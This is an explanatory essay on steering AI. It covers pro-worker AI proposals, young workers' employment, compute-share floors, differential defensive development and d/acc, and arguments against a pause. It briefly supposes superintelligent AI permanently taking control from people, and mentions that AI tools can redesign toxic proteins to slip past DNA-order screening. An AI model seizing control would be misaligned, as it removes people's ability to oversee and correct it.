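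## The case for changing what AI is used for

Some economists think market pressure is already pushing AI in the wrong direction, towards replacing workers instead of making them better at their jobs. In July 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and several colleagues published a statement, "We Must Act Now", asking for incentives and institutions to steer AI towards complementing people. Sixteen Nobel laureates were among the first 200 or so to sign, and the total was nearing 2,000 when Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) appeared. The organisers won this support partly by keeping the text short and vague.

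Three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made a more detailed proposal. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) explain which uses of AI would help workers, why companies neglect those uses, and what governments could do about it.

### Five kinds of technological change

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns a high wage only if employers need it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but a guard earns about $40,000 a year and a controller about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn the guard's job in a few days, while a controller trains for years.

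A new technology can affect expertise in five ways.

| Kind of change | Example | Value of expertise | Workers' share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do the same task faster | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting: an existing machine improves | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Unclear |
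| Automating: a machine takes over the task | A robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers take on experts' tasks | A clip-on sensor lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Up for newcomers, perhaps down for experts | Up or down | Unclear |
| New-task-creating: people have new work that needs new expertise | Fibre-optic networks that electricians must learn to install | Up | Up | Yes |

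Faster work does not always bring higher pay, because prices can fall. What an electrician's hour brings in is

revenue per hour = metres of cable installed per hour × price per metre.

If a better tool lets her install 20 per cent more cable and the price falls by 10 per cent, she brings in 8 per cent more (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). If the price falls by 25 per cent, she brings in 10 per cent less.

Automation raises output, but employers no longer need the expertise that the machine replaces. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which threatened to replace their skill in telling stories. New tasks, by contrast, create demand for expertise. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had specialities that did not exist in 1940.

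The favourable view of new tasks is partly true by definition, because Acemoglu and colleagues count only tasks that require new and scarce expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but these jobs paid little because most people could learn them quickly. New tasks may also go to people other than the workers automation displaces. After 1980, automation mainly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that those workers often lacked the education to do.

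### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the choice with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of these mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They need vocational training and must pass federal exams to become certified.

An airline could buy the Aviation Maintenance Automator, an AI system that gives instructions to a worker wearing a helmet fitted with cameras, microphones and heat sensors. Anyone who can use a screwdriver could do the job, so the airline would have no reason to pay a certified mechanic's wage. Pay would fall even if the airline hired more people, and the developer hopes eventually to replace the workers with robots. Passengers would probably get cheaper flights, and some people would move into these jobs from worse ones.

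The AMT Assistant works with a trained mechanic. She uploads photographs, notes and readings from the aircraft, and the AI asks further questions, recommends tests and fills in the paperwork. It also generates realistic faults for her to practise on. The Assistant creates new tasks, because she can now diagnose rare problems that she could not have solved before. But it also levels expertise, because novices can learn faster, so experienced mechanics face more competition.

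AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, first in simulations and then on the job. It is the only one of the three tools that Acemoglu and colleagues consider unequivocally pro-worker, because the space industry is growing and has almost no existing technicians who could lose out. They admit that such cases are rare.

Some real tools resemble the Assistant. Schneider Electric has one that suggests repairs and drafts maintenance reports, and its engineers reportedly finish the reports in half the time. Nobody has data on how it affected their wages. The evidence is better for a Chinese delivery platform's chatbot, which converts speech to text and back for couriers with hearing impairments. Customers had given these couriers lower ratings than their colleagues, and the chatbot closed the gap.

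Acemoglu and colleagues expect tools that assist people to be useful sooner than full automation, because an assistant that makes mistakes can still be useful if its user notices them. This is plausible, but some combinations of people and AI perform worse than either alone. The advantage would also shrink as AI became more reliable. AGI could also do many of the new tasks created for workers, so creating them would no longer raise wages much.

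Acemoglu and colleagues think AGI is a long way off. In a July interview with Conversations with Tyler, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), Acemoglu said models had advanced faster than he expected in 2024, although useful applications had developed slowly. The case for pro-worker AI is much weaker if Kokotajlo is right that AI could fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

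### Why companies might automate too much

If pro-worker tools make staff more productive, profit-seeking companies should want them. Acemoglu and colleagues give reasons why both employers and developers might not.

An employer may automate to weaken its workers' bargaining position. Suppose a company makes $100 million a year and pays $60 million to skilled staff, who earn more than they could elsewhere because the product depends on them. That leaves $40 million for the owners. With automation, the company would make only $95 million after paying for the machines, but its remaining staff would accept $45 million. The owners would keep $50 million, so they would automate even though the company would make less overall. Managers in a dispute with a union have a similar motive.

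Developers build what employers will buy, and the leading AI companies already know how to sell automation. Start-ups often depend on those companies as customers, suppliers or future owners. Pro-worker tools may take years to develop and require users to learn new habits. Many AI researchers also regard AGI as the field's highest goal, an ambition Acemoglu called "the enemy of pro-worker AI" at a panel reported by MIT Sloan. Speakers there also argued that general models suit electricians and teachers poorly. Acemoglu would like more models trained on good data about particular kinds of work, which would change how companies build AI as well as how people use it.

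These are good reasons to suspect a market failure, but Acemoglu and colleagues have little direct evidence of one. They rely on an informal assessment of where the money goes and acknowledge that automation may simply be more profitable. In the Brookings version of the paper, they write that market failures lead to systematic underinvestment in pro-worker AI, but in the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they write only that these failures "may" do so, which fits the evidence better.

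### Nine policies

The paper lists nine policies. Some would change what developers build and others what employers buy, though several would affect both.

| Policy | Whose behaviour it would mainly change |
|---|---|
| Use public spending on health care and education to favour tools that support staff | Hospitals and schools as employers, and through them developers |
| Hire AI experts in government | Government, which needs them to carry out the other policies |
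| Fund research on how people and AI can work together | Developers |
| Run prize competitions for useful tools | Developers |
| Tax labour and machinery equally | Employers |
| Enforce competition law against dominant AI companies | Developers |
| Give workers a say in how AI is used, and limit intrusive monitoring | Employers |
| Give people rights over work and expertise used to train AI | Developers, and employers that train AI on their own staff |
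| Relax licensing rules that reserve tasks for certain professions | Employers and professional bodies |

Taxing labour and machinery at the same rate could stop employers from replacing workers with machines that cost more before tax. Suppose a worker costs $95,000 a year before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $100,000. With a 25 per cent tax on labour and a 5 per cent tax on machinery, the employer would pay $118,750 for the worker and $105,000 for the machine. It would buy the machine, although the worker is cheaper for society. If both were taxed at 15 per cent, the worker would cost $109,250 and the machine $115,000, so the employer would keep the worker.

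Public spending gives governments more direct influence. American public insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023. Payments and penalties under a 2009 law raised the share of hospitals using electronic health records from about 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in less than a decade. This shows that governments can get a technology adopted quickly, but not that they can pick one that makes staff more valuable.

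Several of the policies would leave some workers worse off. If licensing rules let nurses with AI tools do more of what doctors do, nurses could earn more and patients might pay less, but doctors would face new competition. Acemoglu and colleagues would accept this, though a doctors' union might not consider the policy pro-worker.

### What has happened to young workers

Employment data provide an early test of whether it matters how people use AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They found no widespread job losses from AI up to June 2026. In the occupations most exposed to AI, total employment had grown by about 4 per cent since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, compared with 6 per cent across the whole sample.

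Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and older workers showed no comparable gap.

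Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask its model Claude to do, and found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This is what Acemoglu and colleagues would predict. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data.

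Remote work might explain much of the weakness in junior hiring. Junior staff need supervision and learn by watching experienced colleagues, which is harder from home, according to The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame for weak junior* (2026). Many jobs that can be done from home are also jobs that AI can help with, so a study that measures only one of these influences may attribute the other's effect to it. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI was often indistinguishable from zero.

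The timing of the decline in junior hiring partly supports those who blame remote work. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* dates the start of the decline to early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that Joshua Mask, an economist there, found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after accounting for remote work, and it kept widening until mid-2026. Remote work and AI may both contribute. Companies that split junior jobs into separate tasks for people at home may have made those tasks easier to give to AI.

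We can't tell from either explanation whether anyone can change AI's direction. People in some occupations may hand over more tasks to AI because those tasks are easier to automate, not because a developer chose to build an automating tool. A better test would be to give similar employers different tools for the same job, such as the Automator at some airlines and the Assistant at others, and track hiring, pay and skills for several years.

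Acemoglu's closest example comes from car factories. He told Cowen that when Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers introduced robots, they redesigned jobs to create new tasks, while American companies did not. This suggests employers have a choice, although the countries also differed in other ways that could have affected the result.

### Whether planners can choose the right tools

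Critics doubt that policymakers would know what to choose. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, responded to the July statement by asking how policymakers could steer AI "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine and blamed those who had steered nuclear power for destroying it. The economist Joshua Gans shares the aim of a more equal economy, but in *WTF is pro-worker AI* he doubts that anyone knows what the term means.

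Acemoglu and colleagues supply some of the best evidence for the critics. They describe Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work and checks the results with a camera. They think it could help workers, but they do not think the same of Amazon Flex, the app that hires, monitors and dismisses Amazon's delivery drivers. They guess that the two are technically similar. The difference is how the employer intends to use them. Acemoglu and colleagues say they cannot forecast which model will win, or whether employers will end up using Empowerment Companion for tighter control.

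Even in hindsight, people can disagree about whether a technology helped. Ride-hailing apps made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable, and drivers' average earnings fell from 67 per cent of the national average in 2000 to 55 per cent in 2018. But the apps also let millions of people take up work they evidently preferred to their alternatives. Useful new occupations can also appear without a plan. Hardly anyone called themselves a data scientist before 2008, but by 2024 the United States had 246,000 of them, with median pay of $113,000.

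Cochrane's example is less reassuring than he suggests. In the early 19th century, British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds as factories mechanised their trade. Wages eventually recovered as railways, offices and new industries created skilled work, but many weavers did not live to benefit. Acemoglu also replied that the companies pursuing AGI have already chosen a direction that would displace people from meaningful work.

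He does not want a regulator to decide which AI is pro-worker and ban the rest. He told Cowen, who asked about this, that he had never argued for it and that change should start with the aspirations of technology companies, with public policy in a supporting role. This answers part of the objection, because a government can equalise taxes or enforce competition law without predicting which tools will succeed. It must still judge particular tools when it awards grants or buys software for hospitals, so it should pay for trials first and buy widely only if staff can do more as a result. The critics' argument is strongest against a subsidy for anything with a pro-worker label, since software companies would apply whether or not their tools helped workers.

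### Fixing the share of computing power

Another proposal would let companies and their customers choose the tools, and regulate only how much computing power goes to serving customers. After Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that one of the surest paths to safety was to devote most computing power to serving people rather than to a race towards self-improvement. Townhall, a conservative news site, reported that Meta had pledged to do so.

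In November, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute proposed in Townhall that every leading developer make a similar commitment, reserving at least 75 per cent of its computing power for businesses, researchers and ordinary Americans. President Trump would arrange this through a second voluntary accord, and the outside evaluators that companies had promised to admit under the September accord would check the figures. Kokotajlo's suggested split of 80 to 20 is close to this, but Thayer adds the national goal of having the Genesis Mission, the federal programme for AI in science, cure cancer before the president's term ends. He counts $2.4 billion of promised computing power as a down payment.

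Thayer cites an estimate that leading developers now use less than 40 per cent of their computing power for inference. He describes the rest as aimed at recursive self-improvement, which is too sweeping, because the rest also includes training ordinary products and testing whether they are safe.

The floor would slow research sharply at first. If a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 40 to serve customers, 60 remain for everything else. A 75 per cent floor would cut that to 25. Once the company had 240 units, the remaining quarter would again be 60. A company that doubled its computing power every year would reach that point in about 15 months, and its research could then grow as fast as it could build data centres. A limit on the amount of computing used for research would restrain a growing company for longer than a limit on the share.

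The proposal also treats all service to customers as equally good. A developer could meet the 75 per cent floor by renting out thousands of agents that replace office workers, or by generating videos that keep people scrolling. Zuckerberg and Acemoglu both want AI to serve people, but the Automator and the Assistant would count equally towards the floor.

A focus on cancer would give the computing power a clearer purpose. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year, and Thayer argues that medical discovery may now be limited by computation rather than ideas. Even if he is right, doctors must still test each treatment on patients, which usually takes years. Cancer is also many diseases, so a cure for all of them within one presidential term is very unlikely. A more useful target would be the number of promising treatments that reach trials.

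### Separating use from self-improvement

To enforce the floor, evaluators would have to determine how much of a company's computing serves people and how much improves AI. Inspectors can partly tell training from inference, but the purpose of an operation is much harder to observe.

When Anthropic's engineers ask Claude to write code for its successor, the computation is inference, but it contributes to self-improvement. Reinforcement learning mixes inference and training even more closely. A model that is learning to program may write thousands of programs, which is inference even though nobody outside the company uses them, and the developer then adjusts the model to favour the methods that worked. In contrast, the purpose of training a model to predict how tumours respond to drugs is to help patients.

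Some computing serves both customers and AI research. A customer's conversation with a chatbot can help the customer and later become training data. A biology laboratory and a rival AI developer might buy the same service, one to study cells and the other to build a better model. Whether a company complied could depend on how evaluators classified such cases. Suppose 68 per cent of its computing clearly served customers, 20 per cent clearly went to AI research, and 12 per cent did both. The share serving customers would be 80 per cent if the mixed part were included and 68 per cent if it were not.

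A workable rule would probably start with who requested the computation. Work for unrelated customers would count towards the floor, and work for the company's own staff would not, unless evaluators approved an exception for something like cancer research. Work that mixed the two would count as research, which would give companies a reason to keep them separate. Evaluators would need access to internal records and would have to treat subsidiaries and close partners as part of the company. Otherwise, a company could move its researchers into a new firm, sell that firm computing power, and report the same self-improvement work as service to a customer.

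## The case for developing defences first and dispersing power

Most of the plans so far need somebody to restrain AI companies. Supporters of differential technological development focus more on protection. They want defences to be ready before a danger spreads, so that people are safer even if nobody stops it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in 2002, in *Existential Risks*. He thought that a ban on a profitable technology would probably be violated. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a little cheating does little harm. But a single violation could be fatal if the ban covered tiny machines that can copy themselves in the wild. Bostrom therefore recommended changing the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. In biology, that means promoting vaccines,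 antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be worth having, as house locks are, even though they won't stop a determined burglar. It could also delay a dangerous technology long enough for people to develop a defence.

### Three ways to reduce a risk

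In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea into advice for governments and other funders. They contrast technologies that increase a risk with three kinds that reduce it. The examples here come from Sandberg's chapter of the same name, which draws on the 2022 paper he co-wrote.

| Kind | How it reduces the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the dangerous technology itself | Codes that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon |
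| Defensive | Limits the harm and leaves the technology as it was | Seat belts and airbags |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less danger | Solar power in place of coal |

In AI, alignment research would be a safety technology, and better protection against hackers would be a defensive one. Tool AI is meant as a substitute for autonomous general systems.

Funders don't all have to agree before this work can start. If n people decide independently, and each has a probability p of going ahead, then

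P(at least one goes ahead) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Sandberg expects support for good technologies to work more reliably than attempts to stop bad ones, because one willing actor is enough for a project to go ahead. If ten foundations each have a 30 per cent chance of recognising that a new vaccine deserves money, the chance that at least one funds it is 97 per cent. Likewise, if 100 laboratories each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous experiment is worth doing, the chance that at least one does it is 63 per cent. Sandberg calls this second problem the unilateralist's curse.

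### Order of arrival

Suppose a new technology has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a defence would reduce this to 0.2 per cent. With a yearly risk r, the risk over t years is

P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ.

If the defence arrives five years after the technology, the risk over those five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent, compared with 1 − 0.998⁵, or about 1 per cent, if the defence is there from the start. With the defence in place, it would take about 50 years to accumulate as much risk as in five years without it.

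Delaying the technology by five years would close the gap just as well as speeding up the defence, but people would have to wait for its benefits.

The example assumes a constant yearly risk, although the risk would probably rise as more people got the technology. Fixing the harm may also become harder. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a mathematical study of how fast to scale up a risky technology, accounts for this with a model in which progress on making a technology safe can slow as its use grows.

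The example also assumes that everyone gets the defence at once. If the defence covered only half of the places where a catastrophe could start, the yearly risk would be 1.1 per cent and the five-year risk 5.4 per cent. The example also treats the two technologies as separate, but research on the defence might make the dangerous one arrive sooner. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann thought this problem applied to technology in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes his view that the parts of technology are so intertwined that blocking the harmful ones would require "a total elimination of all technological progress".

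A yearly percentage describes some risks better than others. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates state risks, which continue for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from step risks, which people face once, when they make a particular transition. Building the first superintelligence is mainly a step risk, so the outcome depends on whether researchers have solved alignment by then. A defence developed five years later may be too late to save anyone. The paper concludes that an extra year of delay might well reduce the total risk, but a delay of centuries probably wouldn't, because somebody could invent another dangerous technology in the meantime.

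Bostrom drew nearly the opposite conclusion in 2002 and wanted superintelligence early, partly because it could help people build defences against self-copying machines. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count building superintelligence as a safety measure, though he has come to think it at least plausible that people will need it for defence. People who accept the same principle can therefore disagree about what to build first, depending on which danger they fear most.

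### Buterin's version

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, added a second aim, keeping power dispersed. According to Fortune (2023), his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, he argued that delaying new technology does great harm to people, citing gains in life expectancy. But he makes an exception for superintelligent AI, which he thinks could cause a disaster or permanently take control away from people.

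He calls his approach d/acc. His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), spells this out as "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". He divides defence into four kinds:

- Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working through a war or natural disaster.
- Biological defence includes vaccines and cleaner indoor air.
- Cyber defence covers secure software and cryptography, where people can usually agree on who the attacker is.
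- Information defence helps people judge what they read, and is harder because they often disagree about who is misleading whom.

A d/acc summit in November 2024 also covered brain technology, longevity and decentralised AI, according to the programme for Buterin, Hanson and Dourado's *d/acc closing panel* (2024).

Buterin links the two aims by arguing that free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy, because when attack is easy, frightened people look for a powerful protector. His examples are democratic Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia where many communities long lived beyond the reach of any state. He contrasts them with medieval castles, which were also a defensive technology but made everyone inside depend on the lord.

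This is also his objection to a halt that relies on a strong central authority. Inspectors who could find and close any AI project in the world might prevent a catastrophe, but whoever commanded them would be very hard to resist.

Bostrom is more willing to accept central control and listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting. Barnett and Scher also suggest that surveillance may prevent harm in a world where many people have advanced AI, and ask how to design it so that governments can't easily abuse it. Buterin's approach avoids much of the danger of government abuse but makes the unilateralist's curse worse, since dispersing a dangerous ability increases the number of people who might misuse it. His supporters therefore need to spread defences more widely than the means of attack. That is easy with air filters but much harder with AI models that can be used for both defence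 and attack.

### The emergency limit

Buterin does not rule out restrictions on AI. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025), he would first make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally responsible for harm. If that proved too weak, he would turn to a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give people more time to prepare. A training run that now takes a month would take ten months after a 90 per cent cut, and more than eight years after a 99 per cent cut.

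Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. Each approval would cover all such chips or none, so nobody could switch off a rival's data centres and keep their own running. This is fairer than an off switch that a single government controls. It also differs from Plan A, in which the United States and China could each disable the other's chips.

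Some central power would remain, because any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI computing by refusing to sign. Manufacturers would also have to put the controls into chips years before an emergency, so Buterin's proposal would need much of the same preparation as MIRI's off switch.

### A scenario and some results

The Foresight Institute published a d/acc scenario alongside its tool AI one. In it, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers imagine a world in 2035 where people have coordinated mostly from the bottom up, and better tools for coordination drive progress in science, government and infrastructure. *AI Pathways* describes systems that protect privacy and are built to withstand shocks. Petrini and Erkers consulted Buterin and others who develop such technologies, so their advisers were expert but also sympathetic. They offer the scenario as a plausible future, not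 a forecast. The institute also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus on questions about milestones along the way, which stay open until 2030 and will let readers check parts of the scenario against events.

Some of the technologies already exist. Buterin (2025) pointed to progress on open-source vaccines, growing interest in indoor air quality, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to misleading posts. He also cited cryptographic proofs that let people confirm a fact about themselves, such as their age, without showing the rest of their identity documents. These examples show that work is under way, but they don't measure how much safer it has made anyone.

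Encryption is a clearer success. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the encryption people have relied on, and Sandberg uses the effort to replace it in time as an example of differential development. By the end of October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, one of the largest internet infrastructure companies, used encryption designed to resist such an attack. The new encryption is being deployed before a quantum computer can break the old kind, though spies may have recorded older messages to decrypt later.

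Biological defence has had more mixed results. Companies that make DNA to order check whether customers are asking for dangerous genes, and Sandberg wanted them to do more than compare orders with a list of known threats. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists supported this view by showing that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of the genes for them. After the team helped to update the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Even this large improvement doesn't help if a customer can order from a company that doesn't check.

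AI has also become useful for cyber defence. DARPA, an American military research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used kinds of software, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. ARIA's projects on provably secure software and hardware also support cyber defence.

Private buyers will pay for only some of these defences. A bank will buy software that protects its own accounts, but cleaner air in a railway station benefits everyone who passes through, so no single passenger has much reason to buy the filter. Buterin's 2025 essay discusses ways to fund such public goods, but governments could also pay for them directly or require them in building codes.

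### When a defence helps an attacker

Many technologies are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. Nielsen gives the example of the missile shield President Reagan proposed in the 1980s. It would have protected Americans from Soviet missiles, but a country that no longer feared retaliation might have been more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine can help an aggressor who immunises his own side and then releases the disease. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive, because they might help humans keep up with AI, and others call them "obviously" offensive, because companies or governments could use them to influence people.

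The systems in DARPA's competition have the same problem, because an attacker can use a newly found flaw as easily as a defender can repair it. Buterin is sceptical of military technology for a similar reason. Ukraine, with hardly any navy, destroyed much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, but engineers who help one defender cannot control who uses their work in the next war.

These cases show that funders can't rely on the word "defensive", but some technologies are less ambiguous than others. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether engineers could build things that work only when someone is using them for defence. An air filter comes close. Sandberg thinks the approach works best when a technology acts directly on the problem and people can agree on how to measure the result. Filters pass this test, since researchers can count infections in buildings with and without them. He expects the approach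 to work less well for general-purpose technologies, which have too many indirect effects to predict.

Funders could therefore support filters and vaccines freely, but be more careful with tools that find software flaws, for example by giving them to software makers first. Nielsen also wants independent reviewers from different backgrounds to keep reassessing what counts as protective. This would help because a project can change after its first grant.

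### Whether defences can keep up with AI

Giving defenders a tool first helps only if they use the time. The period of danger is roughly

time exposed = time to install the defence − defenders' head start.

Suppose software makers get a flaw-finding model six months before attackers get an equally good one, and hospitals need nine months to install all the repairs. The hospitals are exposed for three months, or for seven if attackers catch up in two. AI may write the repair in minutes, but the hospital must still test it on machines that keep patients alive. Physical defences take even longer, because builders have to install them.

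Buterin is more optimistic about defenders. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the AI Futures Project's first scenario lets the leading AI gain almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. This criticism is fair, since hospitals, armies and software companies would also be using better AI. He accepts that his argument is stronger if superintelligence takes longer to arrive. The argument is weakest if one company uses recursive self-improvement and keeps its best models to itself, because everyone else would then be defending themselves with much older ones.

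Barnett and Scher are pessimistic that defences would suffice, because an attacker needs only one gap and defences would therefore have to work in every relevant field. They still think accelerating defence could avoid some of the risks. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, adds that some dangers may have no workable defence. People could then protect themselves only by holding back the research that leads to the danger, which would bring back the need for a ban.

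A more capable general model may also discover attacks that nobody has anticipated, which favours broad defences over narrow ones. A vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few related ones, whereas a good air filter removes airborne germs, even those scientists haven't identified. No comparably simple device protects people from an AI system that can change its methods when one fails.

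## The case for staying on the present course

Buterin and Nielsen want to change the order in which technologies arrive. Other people would leave AI on roughly the course its developers have chosen, though their reasons are very different from one another. Some expect AI to bring such rapid growth that halting it would mean halting progress in general. Others expect it to change the economy over decades, which would give governments time to deal with problems as they appear. President Trump wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

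### Growth

Supporters of a pause often say that they like technology and are making an exception for one unusually dangerous kind. Some opponents reply that the exception will keep growing, because if AI becomes able to do most human work, it will eventually produce most inventions and most of the rise in living standards. On this view, a pause today would resemble a pause on electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but radio and computers depended on it.

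Simple growth models give this argument some support. In such a model, the stock of buildings and machines, which economists call capital, grows each year at the rate

growth = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − depreciation.

If people invest 25 per cent of output, each dollar of capital yields 33 cents of output a year, and 5 per cent of capital wears out annually, the capital stock grows by about 3 per cent a year. Investing more raises growth only for a while, because extra machines without extra workers add less and less. AI that replaced workers would remove this limit. If a dollar's worth of chips and robots could produce a dollar of output every year, the economy would grow by 20 per cent a year at the same rate of investment. After ten years it would be about six times as large, compared with 1.3 times at 3 per cent growth.

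These results are sensitive to the assumptions. If chips and robots wore out at 20 per cent a year, growth would be only 5 per cent. The results also depend on AI being able to do nearly every job, because any task that still needs people could delay the rest.

Some opponents of a pause also make a moral argument. Farming destroyed the hunter-gatherers' world, often violently, but history continued and most people today are glad that farming spread. In the same way, they argue, digital minds may one day live most of the lives worth living, so even human extinction would not end everything of value. Few voters are likely to accept this. Critics also point out that the first farmers expected to eat what they grew, and that most hunter-gatherers never chose farming but were displaced by farmers. Similarly, only a small number of people are choosing to build AI now.

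*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* uses nuclear power as a precedent for the economic effects of restricting a technology. American regulators made new plants uneconomic, and countries that still build them use designs from before 1970. This probably slowed American growth over the next 45 years, but other industries kept the economy growing. The precedent is reassuring about a pause in AI development while other industries still produce most growth, but less so about a permanent halt. Coal and gas could replace nuclear power, whereas nothing obvious could replace a technology that did most of the world's research.

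A halt would also leave existing models in use. Some people who take the growth argument seriously expect growth above 5 per cent a year even if models stopped improving in 2027, because companies would keep adapting them, for example to control robots. Others doubt this because many pause proposals would limit the supply of chips, which robot developers need to train their machines in simulation.

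A contributor to the online magazine Persuasion argues that a ban on superintelligence could deprive people of protection as well as income. AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a universal vaccine, so banning the first ability could prevent the second. But the writer also wants government standards, and independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems, so someone can oppose a ban and still support regulation.

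### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also compare AI to electricity but draw nearly the opposite lesson. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else alone. The large gains came when they rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

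Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, divides technological change into four stages: better methods, products that use them, early adoption, and adaptation, when organisations rebuild their work around the technology. He expects adaptation to AI to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, even in software.

Mistakes are one reason for the delay. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in internal tests. In use it missed two thirds of cases, partly because one of its signals was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Similarly, an AI agent that succeeds at 70 per cent of tasks is useful if they are always the same tasks, because a company can give it only those, but much less useful if it might fail at any task. Narayanan's team tested models released over roughly two years and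 found that accuracy rose steeply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three features: being general-purpose, working where mistakes are serious, and working without people. Aguirre wants governments to forbid a similar combination. If Narayanan is right, customers already have good reason to avoid it, but that reason would weaken as agents became more reliable.

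Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the belief that a technology follows a fixed course whatever people do. They would try to influence how people use AI more than which models companies build. A model that writes a persuasive email, for instance, has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief. They would therefore rely on email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which also work against scam emails written by people.

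They call this approach resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. The approach includes early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. They oppose most attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licences for developers and bans on publishing model weights. Those rules would concentrate power, and a single leak or a cheaper training method could make them ineffective.

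*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes three features that make a policy extraordinary: acting on harm that has not happened yet, restricting people who did not cause the harm, and bypassing normal lawmaking. MIRI's treaty would have at least the first two. The paper's cautionary example is encryption, whose export the American government restricted. The government also investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. It later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

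Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts of misuse, because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Their case on misuse depends on AI helping defenders at least as much as attackers. They point out that for years programs have found software flaws faster than people could, and that defenders benefited because they knew their own systems best. They accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that the federal government has done little to help them. Resilience would therefore need a large programme of public work that hardly anyone has started.

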